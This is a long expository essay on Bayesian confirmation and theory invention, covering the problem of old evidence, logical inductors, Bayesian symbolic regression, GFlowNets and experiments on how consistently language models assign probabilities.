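Karl Popper made invention central to his account of science, critical rationalism. He held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then try to refute them. In his view, surviving a test doesn't make a theory probable, and scientists shouldn't aim for probable theories anyway, because the most probable claims say very little. The physicist David Deutsch, Popper's best-known living defender, notes that "The sun is powered by nuclear fusion" explains why the sun shines, while its negation explains nothing. Yet if the theory has a credence of 90%, its negation must have 10%, so Deutsch concludes that increasing credence can't be the aim of science.

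A Bayesian can accept that premise. Credence measures how likely a claim is to be true, not how much it explains. The negation in Deutsch's example is a catch-all, so it explains little and makes no definite predictions. Critical rationalism also has trouble with practical decisions. An engineer who must choose between two designs today may have an unrefuted theory in favour of each and still need to know which theory to rely on. Ngo himself thinks that critical rationalists discard a lot of insight, for instance by rejecting induction.

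### Does the universal prior already contain every theory?

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach can answer the problem of new theories more directly. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable theory, including those that nobody has thought of. An agent that used it would need no catch-all and would never experience awareness growth, provided that the truth is computable. General relativity would have been on its list in 1860. If the right theory of quantum gravity takes 10,000 bits to write down, it is on the list now, and the log-loss guarantee already covers it. Inventing theories would then be a shortcut for agents that can't run every program.

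In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo answers that such an ideal is a different kind of thing from reasoning. He compares it to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists of a gigantic lookup table. Suppose the table contains the best possible action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. Blockhead would behave like a perfect superintelligence for a million years, but studying it would teach nobody how to think, because it only looks up answers. Ngo thinks a Solomonoff predictor has the same defect. It simulates every possible universe up to the present and discards those that don't match the evidence, without having to form a concept or decide which idea is worth pursuing.

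One commenter defends the Bayesian ideal by comparing it to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine with the highest possible efficiency. Thermodynamic equations don't improve a real engine directly, but engineers who understand them can sometimes see where it wastes energy. Another commenter gives a similar example from a large company's spelling and grammar checker. They realized that code scattered across many files was in effect multiplying a prior by the evidence, and that two exponents differed for no good reason. This led them to discover that the test data overlapped with the training data, and the checker improved after they fixed the evaluation.

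That is good evidence that the Bayesian ideal can help people find mistakes, but it doesn't answer Ngo's point about invention, because the checker weighed possibilities that the program already had. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits, so no physical agent can find a theory of that length by trying them all. A real agent has to choose a tiny fraction of the possible programs to consider, whether people, search programs or language models propose them. All the others are in its catch-all, and the universal prior doesn't determine which of them the agent should try next.

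## Known evidence and consequences not yet worked out

An agent can have the right theory on its list and not know what the theory predicts. Applying Bayes' rule requires the theory's likelihood, which may take years to calculate. The standard account of credences does not allow for this ignorance, because it assumes that an agent knows every consequence of what it believes.

### Why a proof is never news

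If statement A implies statement B, then B is true whenever A is, so the axioms of probability require P(A) ≤ P(B). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates a consequence of this with the digits of π. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit too, even if it has never calculated it. Two logically equivalent statements must also have the same probability, since each implies the other.

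Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. An agent that had it and accepted the axioms of mathematics would have been certain of Fermat's Last Theorem centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

Real reasoners, whether people or machines, change their minds by thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer whose output someone can't predict. That person needs an observation to learn the output if it depends on a hidden coin toss, but can work it out by thinking if it is a distant digit of π. Bayes' rule gives no guidance on how credences should change during that thinking.

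The demand looks even stranger under the Dutch book argument, by which anyone who knows less mathematics than their bookmaker is irrational. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, and sell a ticket for 0.10 that pays 1 if it is. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has calculated it can buy the ticket and be certain of gaining 0.90. Garrabrant and colleagues credit this objection to the philosopher Ellery Eells, and trace the wider problem back to I. J. Good in 1950.

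### Mercury's orbit as old evidence

The best-known difficulty of this kind comes from the philosopher Clark Glymour's chapter *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980). Astronomers had known about the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein announced general relativity. Let E be the shift and T the theory. Since the physicists of 1915 were already certain of E, P(E) was 1. P(E | T) was then also 1, because what is certain stays certain whatever else one supposes. Bayes' rule gives

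P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T)

The shift therefore couldn't raise the theory's probability. Even if the physicists were slightly unsure of the shift, it could barely raise the probability, because P(T | E) can't exceed P(T)/P(E). If they were 99% sure, a theory with a credence of 10% could rise to 10.1% at most. Jefferys and Berger's Bayes factor for Mercury avoids the problem only by treating the measurement as if nobody had seen it.

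Physicists took Mercury's orbit, which was already known, as strong support for general relativity. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, writes that it confirmed the theory much more than some new observations did. But as Eells puts the difficulty, the Bayesian account seems to imply that known evidence can't support a newly invented theory.

Philosophers distinguish a static and a dynamic version of the problem. The static problem is why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for relativity today. It also applies to evidence that was new when it was found, because the 1919 eclipse result had a probability of 1 once astronomers accepted it. The dynamic problem is why Einstein's confidence in relativity rose when he used the theory to work out the orbit, although he had observed nothing new.

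### Pretending not to know

Colin Howson defends a counterfactual answer to the static problem in *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991). He argues that the agent should imagine its beliefs without E and ask how much learning E would change its odds on T. This works well for the ten trials, because an agent that has seen the result can still calculate how probable each theory made it.

The philosopher Charles Chihara objected that the evidence E is hard to subtract from a physicist's beliefs because it is connected to other beliefs. A physicist who deletes "Mercury's orbit shifts" may still believe that astronomers searched for a planet to explain the shift, which implies that the shift exists. Using the physicist's actual credences from before learning E doesn't solve this, because belief in E may have grown gradually, and without E the theory might never have been formulated. Sprenger concludes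 that in such cases Howson's method can't determine whether E supports the theory strongly, weakly or not at all.

Howson argues that such objections are easily dissolved. But Xu, in *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas*, doubts both that anyone can work out the imagined background beliefs and that they would fix a definite credence. These doubts matter less for an AI system that stores its priors separately from its data, since it can recalculate the odds with any observation left out, provided it already has a likelihood for each theory.

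David Christensen proposed measuring support as P(T | E) − P(T | not E) instead of as the rise in T's probability. If T implies E, the second term is zero, so support for the theory that rose from 10% to 10.1% is 10.1 percentage points instead of 0.1. But if E is completely certain, the second term requires dividing by zero.

Demski writes in *Problem of Old Evidence* that Bayesians usually pretend all the theories were present from the start. That pretense would also give credit to "Dr. Bad", the paper's name for someone who builds a theory just to reproduce Mercury's orbit. The paper attributes a reply to the AI researcher Marcus Hutter: a prior based on description length penalizes such tailored theories, as it did with the coin tosses. But this reply still assumes that the agent can see at once what each theory predicts.

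### Learning what a theory implies

Daniel Garber's 1983 reply drops that assumption. In 1915 Einstein learned R, the fact that T implies E; he already knew E. Garber treats R as a separate statement that an agent can be unsure of. The agent only has to respect simple logical rules, such as that T and R together imply E. Garber proved that there are infinitely many coherent ways to assign such credences in which learning R raises the probability of T, even though E is already certain.

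Suppose an agent has 20% credence in a theory T and is certain that T implies some definite shift in Mercury's orbit, but hasn't worked out which. It gives a 30% chance that T implies the observed shift and a 70% chance that T implies a different one. A different shift would refute T, so the agent's entire 20% credence in T falls within the 30% chance that T implies the observed shift. Learning that T does imply the observed shift therefore raises the agent's credence in T to 0.2/0.3, or about 67%.

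The weak point is the certainty that T implies some definite shift. John Earman pointed out that Einstein himself lacked it, since he had no proof that his solution of the equations was the only one. Richard Jeffrey had also offered a weaker assumption, under which learning that T makes some definite prediction about E doesn't lower the agent's credence in T. If R′ is the statement that T implies a wrong prediction, then

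P(T | R) = P(T | R or R′) × (1 + P(R′)/P(R))

Under Jeffrey's assumption, the first factor on the right is at least P(T), so learning R raises the theory's probability. But if R and R′ are equally likely, learning R must at least double that probability, so the assumption can't hold for any theory that starts above 50%. Old evidence should be able to support such theories too. Sprenger adds that precise predictions are a reason to investigate a theory but not to believe it.

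Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015) let the agent learn that T explains E, without requiring a strict deduction. Sprenger's version, from the same year, combines Garber's idea with Howson's. It uses the credences of a scientist who understands the theories but doesn't know all the observations, and makes three assumptions:

- If T is true and implies E, then E is certain.
- If T is false, learning what it implies doesn't change the probability of E.
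- If T is true but doesn't imply E, then E isn't too probable.

Sprenger defends the second with the example of Steven, who has had to cancel a ski trip. If Steven says he would have bought a new jacket for the trip, his friends can't infer from this whether he will buy one now.

Suppose that, before taking E into account, the scientist has a 20% credence in T and, independently, a 50% credence in R, the claim that T implies E. E has a probability of 10% unless T is true and implies it. Updating on E alone raises the credence in T to 58%, and learning R as well raises it to 71%. If the scientist instead learns that T doesn't imply E, the credence in T falls back to 20%. This also distinguishes Einstein from Dr. Bad, who designed a theory to fit E. Learning R adds nothing in Dr. Bad's case because it's no surprise that the theory fits.

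Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects that Einstein already knew about the orbit when he made his discovery, so the explanation has to work with the beliefs he actually had. The objection fails if an agent reached its present credences by updating the imagined ones on E, because learning R would then actually raise its credence from 58% to 71%. But few scientists formed their beliefs this way.

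In *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney (2019) argues that both 2015 versions of Garber's solution are "either unsound or under-motivated". Howson (2017) makes the stronger claim that no Garber-style solution can succeed, and argues that a standard Bayesian solution was available all along. In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) write that no solution counts as definitive. They propose that known evidence supports a theory when scientists become more confident that the theory is the only way to account for that evidence. The strength of old evidence then depends on a judgement about theories nobody has thought of, which is hard to make.

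Glymour himself took the more radical view that evidence bears on a theory because of a structural connection between them, and that degrees of belief are at best a by-product. Sprenger replies that this rejects the whole Bayesian account of confirmation, which has succeeded with other puzzles. Still, Garber's approach answers only part of Glymour's objection, since it explains why discovering R raised Einstein's confidence but not why E itself is evidence.

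### Radical probabilism

In all these replies, an agent changes its credences by becoming certain of a statement and applying Bayes' rule. Jeffrey denied that updating always requires such certainty. Suppose the agent of the ten trials, with its initial credence of one third in theory B, glimpses the result of one trial in bad light and becomes 70% sure it was a success. Certainty of a success would raise its credence in B to 44%, and certainty of a failure would lower it to 17%. Jeffrey's rule weights these two values by the agent's confidence in each result, which gives 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.17, or about 36%.

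Radical probabilism allows an agent to move from one coherent set of credences to any other, for instance after thinking. Each credence must eventually converge, because otherwise a bookmaker could keep profiting by buying betting tickets from the agent when its credence was low and selling them back when it was high.

This allows for Einstein's change of mind without identifying a statement that he learned, but it offers little guidance on which change to make. It also requires the agent to satisfy the axioms at every moment, so the agent must still be certain of the digits of π unless it treats mathematical statements as separate facts, as Garber did.

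### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues relax the axioms themselves. Their reasoner, a logical inductor, may have incoherent credences as long as nobody can exploit them for ever with a reasonable amount of calculation. They define this with a market:

1. A slow process proves theorems. By day n it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
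2. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every statement. A share pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 0.75 represents a credence of 75%.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, and its running time may grow only polynomially with n (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ).
4. To find what a trader might be worth, one values its shares under every combination of true and false that the theorems proved so far don't rule out.
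5. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without limit.

A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, and the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader can buy one share a day. Once the statement is proved, the trader gains 50 cents on each new share, and it has risked only what it spent before the proof. Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which statements are true. If at least one of two statements must be true and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost 5 dollars and pay at least 10.

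The market must also price statements about itself, such as "The price of this statement is below 50 cents today." Traders want to buy when the price is below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and to sell at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require that a trader's orders change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

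The algorithm builds such a reasoner by combining the traders. It limits each trader to a budget, then adds their orders together, giving smaller weights to traders further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The combined trader can therefore gain at most 1 dollar in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no trader can.

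### What the market learns, and how slowly

Every price eventually settles, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting forever by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, with a price of 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. A statement that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute gets a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.

A logical inductor can also become confident in claims long before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running it on the nth input would prove the claim for that input, but might take far longer than n days. Because the claim for the nth input is easy to write down, the inductor's credence in it on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust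 Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning.

This improves on Garber's proof that suitable credences exist, because it restricts how an agent's credences in unproved statements can develop. But the guarantees concern long-run behaviour. At any given time, the agent's credence in a particular statement can be badly wrong, and no program can calculate in general how long the error will last. Such a program would give, for any theorem and any level below 1, a deadline by which the agent's credence in the theorem must pass that level. The credence in an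 unprovable statement settles below 1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. The program could then be used to decide whether any statement is provable, which is impossible.

The reasoner also can't direct its thinking towards a question that matters for a decision. It solves the problem of old evidence only in what Garrabrant and colleagues call a "weak sense". It gets better at finding patterns in data it already has, but it does so by running through all the efficient traders, which is no more practical a way to invent general relativity than running through all programs.

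Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors aren't meant for practical use, and describe the running time as "abysmal". They suggest trying a small market that covers a limited subject, includes only very fast traders, and uses standard approximation methods to find roughly stable prices. They leave open whether prices in such a market would come to follow logical patterns in practice.

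## Computing the weights

Computing exact Bayesian weights is usually as impractical as running a full logical inductor. An agent comparing only theories A and B has to calculate two likelihoods, multiply each by its theory's prior, and add the products. With a realistic set of theories, the sum has too many terms, and each term can be hard to calculate.

### Too many theories, too many parameters

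When the rival theories are causal graphs, the number of terms in P(D), the denominator of Bayes' rule, grows very quickly with the number of variables. A causal graph joins variables with arrows from causes to effects, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its start. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs, ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, and twenty allow about 2 × 10⁷². A computer evaluating a billion graphs per second would need about 130 years to get through all the graphs for ten variables.

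If a theory has adjustable parameters, its marginal likelihood is an integral. Trying 100 values for each parameter takes a million evaluations for three parameters and 10²⁰ for ten. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, avoid the integral by assuming that the likelihood has one sharp peak:

ln P(D | T) ≈ ln(likelihood at the best-fitting values) − ½(k + 1) ln N

Here k is the number of parameters, N is the number of observations, and the extra 1 stands for the unknown size of the measurement noise. With 1,000 observations, another parameter has to make the data about 32 times as probable to be worth including. The formula is quick to compute, but it leaves out the width of the parameter prior, which can determine the result in close cases such as the dispute over dark energy.

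The sum P(D) is easier to avoid, because it cancels when an agent compares two theories by their odds.

### Random search over formulas

Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian machine scientist*, used such comparisons to search for formulas that describe a dataset. Their program applies Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position:

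1. The program starts with a very simple formula, such as a single constant.
2. It proposes a random change. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022) gives examples that start from θ × x₁. The program might change the operation (θ + x₁), add a term (θ × x₁ + x₂) or replace a whole block (θ × exp(x₂)).
3. It divides the new formula's prior times marginal likelihood by the old formula's.
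4. If the ratio is at least 1, it moves to the new formula. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, it counts the old formula again.

In the long run, the share of steps that the program spends on each formula approaches that formula's posterior. (If some changes are easier to propose than to reverse, the ratio needs a correction.) After eight successes in ten trials, theory B had a posterior of 77.5% and theory A had 22.5%. The program always accepts a proposed move from A to B, but accepts only 29% of proposed moves from B to A. Moves in the two directions balance when the program spends 77.5% of its steps on B.

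To predict a new measurement, the program can simply average the forecasts of the formulas it has visited.

The prior comes from 4,080 formulas on Wikipedia. It gives a formula a probability proportional to exp[−Σ(αn + βn²)], where n is the number of times an operation such as multiplication or sine appears. The program's designers chose α and β for each operation to match its frequency on Wikipedia. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, but point out that giving every formula the same prior would favour complicated ones, because there are exponentially more of them.

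The 2020 program recovered a known formula from 400 noisy data points. In the 2025 paper, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compare it with PySR, a popular program that evolves formulas and then picks one by a rule of thumb. When the data were a constant plus noise, the Bayesian program always found the constant, while PySR always chose a more complicated formula. PySR looks for the point where extra complexity stops improving the fit much, and the simplest formula can never be that point. The test clearly demonstrates this flaw, but it covers only very simple formulas, and PySR ran with its default settings.

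*Fundamental limits* shows that above a certain noise level, no algorithm can identify the true formula from the data alone. Near that level, many quite different formulas have similar posterior probabilities, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo write that this seems to be normal with real data.

### How a random walk gets stuck

A random walk can also get stuck when the data are good enough. Suppose the program has found a decent formula, and every route to a better one passes through a formula that is 20 nats worse. It will accept that step about once in 500 million proposals. Until then, it reports a high posterior for its current formula, and its output doesn't reveal the problem.

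One remedy is parallel tempering, which *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations* (2025) uses to find differential equations from scarce, noisy data. This method runs several walks at once, some of which shrink all differences in log-posterior. A walk that divides them by ten would accept the 20-nat step about 14% of the time. The walks occasionally swap formulas, so a formula found by one of these walks can reach the walk that uses the correct posterior. *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) instead starts several walks from different random formulas.

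Bomarito and Leser (2025), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling*, replace the single walk with a population of 2,000 formulas. They also temper the marginal likelihoods by raising each to the power η, which increases from 0 to 1 in stages. At each stage the program copies formulas with high weights, drops many with low weights, and changes the copies with ten short MCMC steps.

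The test used 12 difficult equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with 500 data points for each and about 10% noise. The program overfitted on 5 of the 12, while similar evolutionary programs overfitted on almost all of them. The formula that appeared most often in the final population also predicted new data better than the one with the highest score. This makes sense if a formula's frequency reflects its posterior probability, although the match is approximate because the program doesn't correct for proposing some changes more often than their reverses.

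### GFlowNets

MCMC moves from one theory to a similar one, so it can take a long time to reach a very different theory. In amortised inference, most of the computation goes into training a neural network, which can then produce theories quickly. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, for this purpose in 2021. It builds each theory from scratch, one piece at a time, and is trained to produce every theory with a probability proportional to its prior times its marginal likelihood.

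Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) applied generative flow networks to causal graphs in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*. Their network starts from a graph with no arrows, and at each step it either adds one or stops. In the simplest case, with two variables X and Y, prior times marginal likelihood might be 2 for the graph with no arrow and 3 each for X → Y and Y → X (in arbitrary units). The two arrows often get equal values because observation alone can't always reveal which variable is the cause. A correctly trained network stops at once with probability 2/8 and adds each arrow with probability 3/8.

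Larger graphs are harder, because a graph with k arrows can arise in k! different orders. Five arrows allow 120 orders, and the network mustn't produce a graph more often just because there are more ways to build it. Deleu and colleagues enforce this with a condition on every pair of graphs G and G′, where G′ is G plus one arrow:

R(G′) × P(back to G | G′) × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(add the arrow | G) × P(stop | G′)

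R is the prior times the marginal likelihood. The backward step follows a fixed rule, such as removing one of the arrows at random. In the example, for the move from no arrow to X → Y, the left side is 3 × 1 × 2/8 and the right side is 2 × 3/8 × 1, so both equal 0.75. If the two sides are equal for every such pair of graphs, the network samples from the exact posterior. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. This requires only the ratio R(G′)/R(G), so P(D) cancels again.

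For five variables, Deleu and colleagues could calculate the exact posterior over all 29,281 graphs. Across 20 different true graphs, with 100 data points for each, the network's probabilities for individual arrows closely matched the exact ones. With 20 variables, the network did about as well as the best rival methods.

The results were weaker on real data. One test used measurements of 11 proteins in 853 immune cells and compared the results with a graph drawn by biologists. The score was the chance that a method ranks a real arrow above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The GFlowNet scored 0.54 and no method exceeded 0.55, though the biologists' graph may be incomplete. Adding experiments that disturbed the cells raised the GFlowNet's score to 0.70, compared with 0.67 for MCMC. An earlier study that calculated the exact probability of every arrow had scored 0.82, so much of the remaining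 error probably came from the approximation rather than the data.

The largest graphs in the paper have 50 variables, so they are tiny compared with a scientific theory written in ordinary language. Deleu and colleagues also warn that the method may have trouble as datasets grow. Researchers have since applied GFlowNets to molecules, evolutionary trees and the fine-tuning of language models, according to *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026).

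GFlowNets can also miss whole groups of good theories. Training tests the condition only on graphs that the network builds, so graphs it never builds add nothing to the measured error. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) tries to fix this by adding a second network to guide exploration, but none of the three algorithms it compared was consistently best on causal graphs with five to eight variables.

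### Language models as proposers

Reaching a complicated theory through random changes or one arrow at a time is slow. A language model can write a whole candidate theory at once, as text or code, and draw on what it learned in training. A separate program then calculates how well each candidate predicts the data and weights it accordingly.

In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), Piriyakulkij and colleagues used this approach on a game like Zendo, in which players discover a hidden rule by testing examples. A language model suggested rules in ordinary language, and a Monte Carlo algorithm updated their weights after each test. The combination found the true rule more often than earlier methods in which a language model proposed and revised the rules.

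If the model has already seen the data, theories that fit well will appear more often among its proposals. A program that treats this frequency as the prior and multiplies it by the likelihood counts the same evidence twice. The program can correct the error by dividing each weight by the probability that the model would propose that theory, but this probability can be hard to calculate when the model could word the theory in many ways.

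Long theories are also hard to find. WorldCoder writes a single program to describe how an environment works, but *PoE-World* (2025) reports that searching for such a program becomes too hard beyond simple grid games. It instead uses many small programs, each describing one part of the environment, and multiplies their probabilities. It built models of Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge* from a short demonstration, and these were accurate enough for planning.

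Multiplying probabilities is different from averaging over theories. Suppose one program gives an event a probability of 50% and another gives it 90%. An equally weighted average is 70%, while multiplying and rescaling gives 90%, because a 50% probability favors neither outcome. Averaging suits rival theories, only one of which can be true. The small programs in PoE-World are parts of one theory, so their weights don't measure how likely each is to be true.

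### Choosing the next experiment

The weights can also help an agent decide which experiment to run next. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment with the highest expected information gain:

EIG = H(result) − average over theories T of H(result | T)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of p × log₂(1/p). The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty about the result that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which theory was true. The difference is how much the agent expects the result to reduce its uncertainty about the theories.

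Suppose an agent gives A and B equal credences and can afford one more trial. It can repeat the old experiment or run a new one, for which A predicts a 5% chance of success and B predicts 40%:

| | Old experiment | New experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success under A | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of success under B | 80% | 40% |
| Uncertainty about the result | 0.93 bits | 0.77 bits |
| Average uncertainty if the theory were known | 0.86 bits | 0.63 bits |
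| Expected information gain | 0.07 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Credence in B after a success | 62% | 89% |
| Credence in B after a failure | 29% | 39% |

The new experiment is about twice as informative, even though its result is easier to predict. An agent that chose the experiment with the less predictable result would wrongly pick the old one, because much of its uncertainty is chance that neither theory can explain.

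### Twenty Questions

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, combine this rule with a language model that proposes the theories. Their main test is Twenty Questions, where a player has to identify something by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. The "theories" are the possible answers, such as particular animals, and the "experiments" are the questions. Each turn has five steps:

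1. The language model lists varied candidates that might fit the answers so far.
2. The model checks each candidate against every earlier answer. The program removes any that make one of those answers too improbable, and gives the rest equal weights.
3. The model suggests several questions that would divide the remaining candidates.
4. For each question and candidate, the model estimates the probability of "yes", and the program calculates the expected information gain.
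5. The program asks the best question and records the answer.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. A separate copy of a language model knew the target and answered the questions, and the player never saw the list of targets. These are the success rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
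|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asks questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model reasons in writing before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Program picks the question that splits the candidates most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM using only uncertainty about the answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM with the model choosing the question | 70% | 50% | 42% |

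The full method also did best with each of the other five models. Checking candidates against earlier answers helped most, because the models often suggested ones that those answers had already ruled out. Calculating the information gain also helped, because the models were worse than the calculation at picking the best question from the same list. Each figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

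The method also improved film recommendations for 200 simulated users, though the advantage over simple prompting was less clear. The second term in the formula matters here because a question can have a very uncertain answer that gives no information about a user's film preferences, such as a question about their favourite ice cream.

BED-LLM only approximates Bayes' rule. If two candidates pass the check, they get the same weight, even if one fits the earlier answers perfectly and the other makes them fairly improbable. Errors are also unusually easy to correct in Twenty Questions. When only one candidate remains, the program asks whether it is correct and looks for others if the answer is no, whereas scientists can't ask nature whether a theory is true. The models in the test are also old, and Filbry and colleagues suggest that newer ones that reason and run code may no longer need such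 a program to update their beliefs.

### Tournaments and scores

AI systems that try to automate research usually don't calculate posteriors. Filbry and colleagues write that these systems typically judge hypotheses by rules of thumb or experimental scores. One well-known example is Google's Co-Scientist, which *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes as a group of AI agents that collaborates with scientists. The 2025 preprint that introduced the system describes a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs and receive Elo ratings, as chess players do.

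On the usual Elo scale, a hypothesis with a 400-point lead over another should win about 10 of 11 comparisons between them. That isn't the probability that it is true, because the judges may prefer it for being original or well written, and every hypothesis in the tournament could be false. Averaging experimental scores gives a hypothesis that predicted 4 of 5 results correctly the same score as one that predicted 400 of 500, although there is much more evidence for the second.

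These methods are still reasonable for deciding what to investigate. They take little effort and work for hypotheses that are too vague to assign probabilities to results, as many early ideas in science are. They become risky when someone needs to know how likely a hypothesis is to be true.

### Confident weights from an incomplete search

Every method in this section gives weights only to the theories it has found. Suppose a search finds two theories, and prior times likelihood is 10⁻⁵⁰ for the first and 10⁻⁵³ for the second, so the first gets a weight of 99.9%. If the search missed a third theory for which this product is 10⁻⁴⁰, the first theory's true posterior is about one in ten billion. The search can miss a theory even if it is in the agent's set and has a reasonable prior.

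Running several searches from different starting points can reveal the problem if their results disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the problem is absent, especially if the same language model proposes the theories each time. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to concentrate heavily on a few candidates, even after careful prompting. Comparing a method's results with the exact posterior is a more convincing test, which Deleu and colleagues carried out for five variables, but it is possible only for small problems.

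Choosing experiments by expected information gain can make the problem worse. If all the theories the agent has found predict that an experiment will succeed 99% of the time, the experiment's expected information gain is zero, so the agent never runs it. But a correct theory that the agent missed might predict that the experiment will usually fail, and a few trials would then show that something was wrong with the agent's list. An agent can guard against this by running some experiments on which all its theories agree, but the formula for expected information gain can't determine how many.

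## How well language models weigh hypotheses

A language model has no separate program for Bayes' rule unless someone adds one. It reads evidence and writes probabilities as text, so only experiments can show whether those probabilities change as the rule requires. The results depend heavily on whether the model writes out the calculation before it answers, a step developers call reasoning.

In three tests, Filbry and colleagues checked whether a model's probabilities agree with each other, how far they are from the exact posterior, and how much probability the true hypothesis ends up with when the model also chooses the experiments.

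### Probabilities from separate chats

For the first test, Filbry and colleagues built 30 scenarios from forecasting questions about politics, markets and technology. Ten checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, ten checked whether a stricter condition gets a probability no higher than a looser one, and ten checked whether two wordings of the same question get the same answer. A model that fails any of these checks is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee it a loss.

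The researchers first asked every question in a separate chat. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas region by a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios produced a contradiction.

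When the questions came in one chat, where the model could see its earlier answers, Gemini's rate fell to 10%. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, contradicted itself in one of 30 scenarios.

The test counts any difference as a failure, even one between 30% and 35%. The models' answers also vary somewhat at random, so asking the same question twice could produce a failure. Consistency within a chat is easier, because a model can subtract its previous answer from 100%. But an error like the one about Taiwan is too large to dismiss, and an AI system that spreads a research project over many chats could easily make a similar one. Filbry and colleagues therefore recommend that such a system keep an explicit record of its current probabilities.

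### Animals and invented proteins

The other two tests used games. In 20 Questions, the model had to identify one of 40 animals without seeing the list. Nobody can say exactly how probable a "yes" to "Does it swim?" is for every animal, so the researchers took these likelihoods from the model and used them to calculate the posterior. The game therefore tests whether a model's overall judgement agrees with its separate judgements about each question and animal.

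ProteinWorld has an external right answer. Each of its five worlds contains eight fictional proteins with eight measurable properties, and the model can choose from six experiments to identify its protein. The names and numbers are invented, so the model can't have learned the answer in training. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein and the probability distributions of all properties and measurements.

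In a smaller example, the model has to judge which of four equally probable proteins an experiment measured. The experiment found a Helix-Torsion Index of −1.47. This index averages −0.78 in Xylocorein and 0.94 in Nebulase, and the other two proteins practically never have a value as low as −1.47. Under the normal distributions in the prompt, the measurement has a probability density of 0.354 for Xylocorein and 0.012 for Nebulase, so the posteriors are 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, and the exact posteriors with reasoning.

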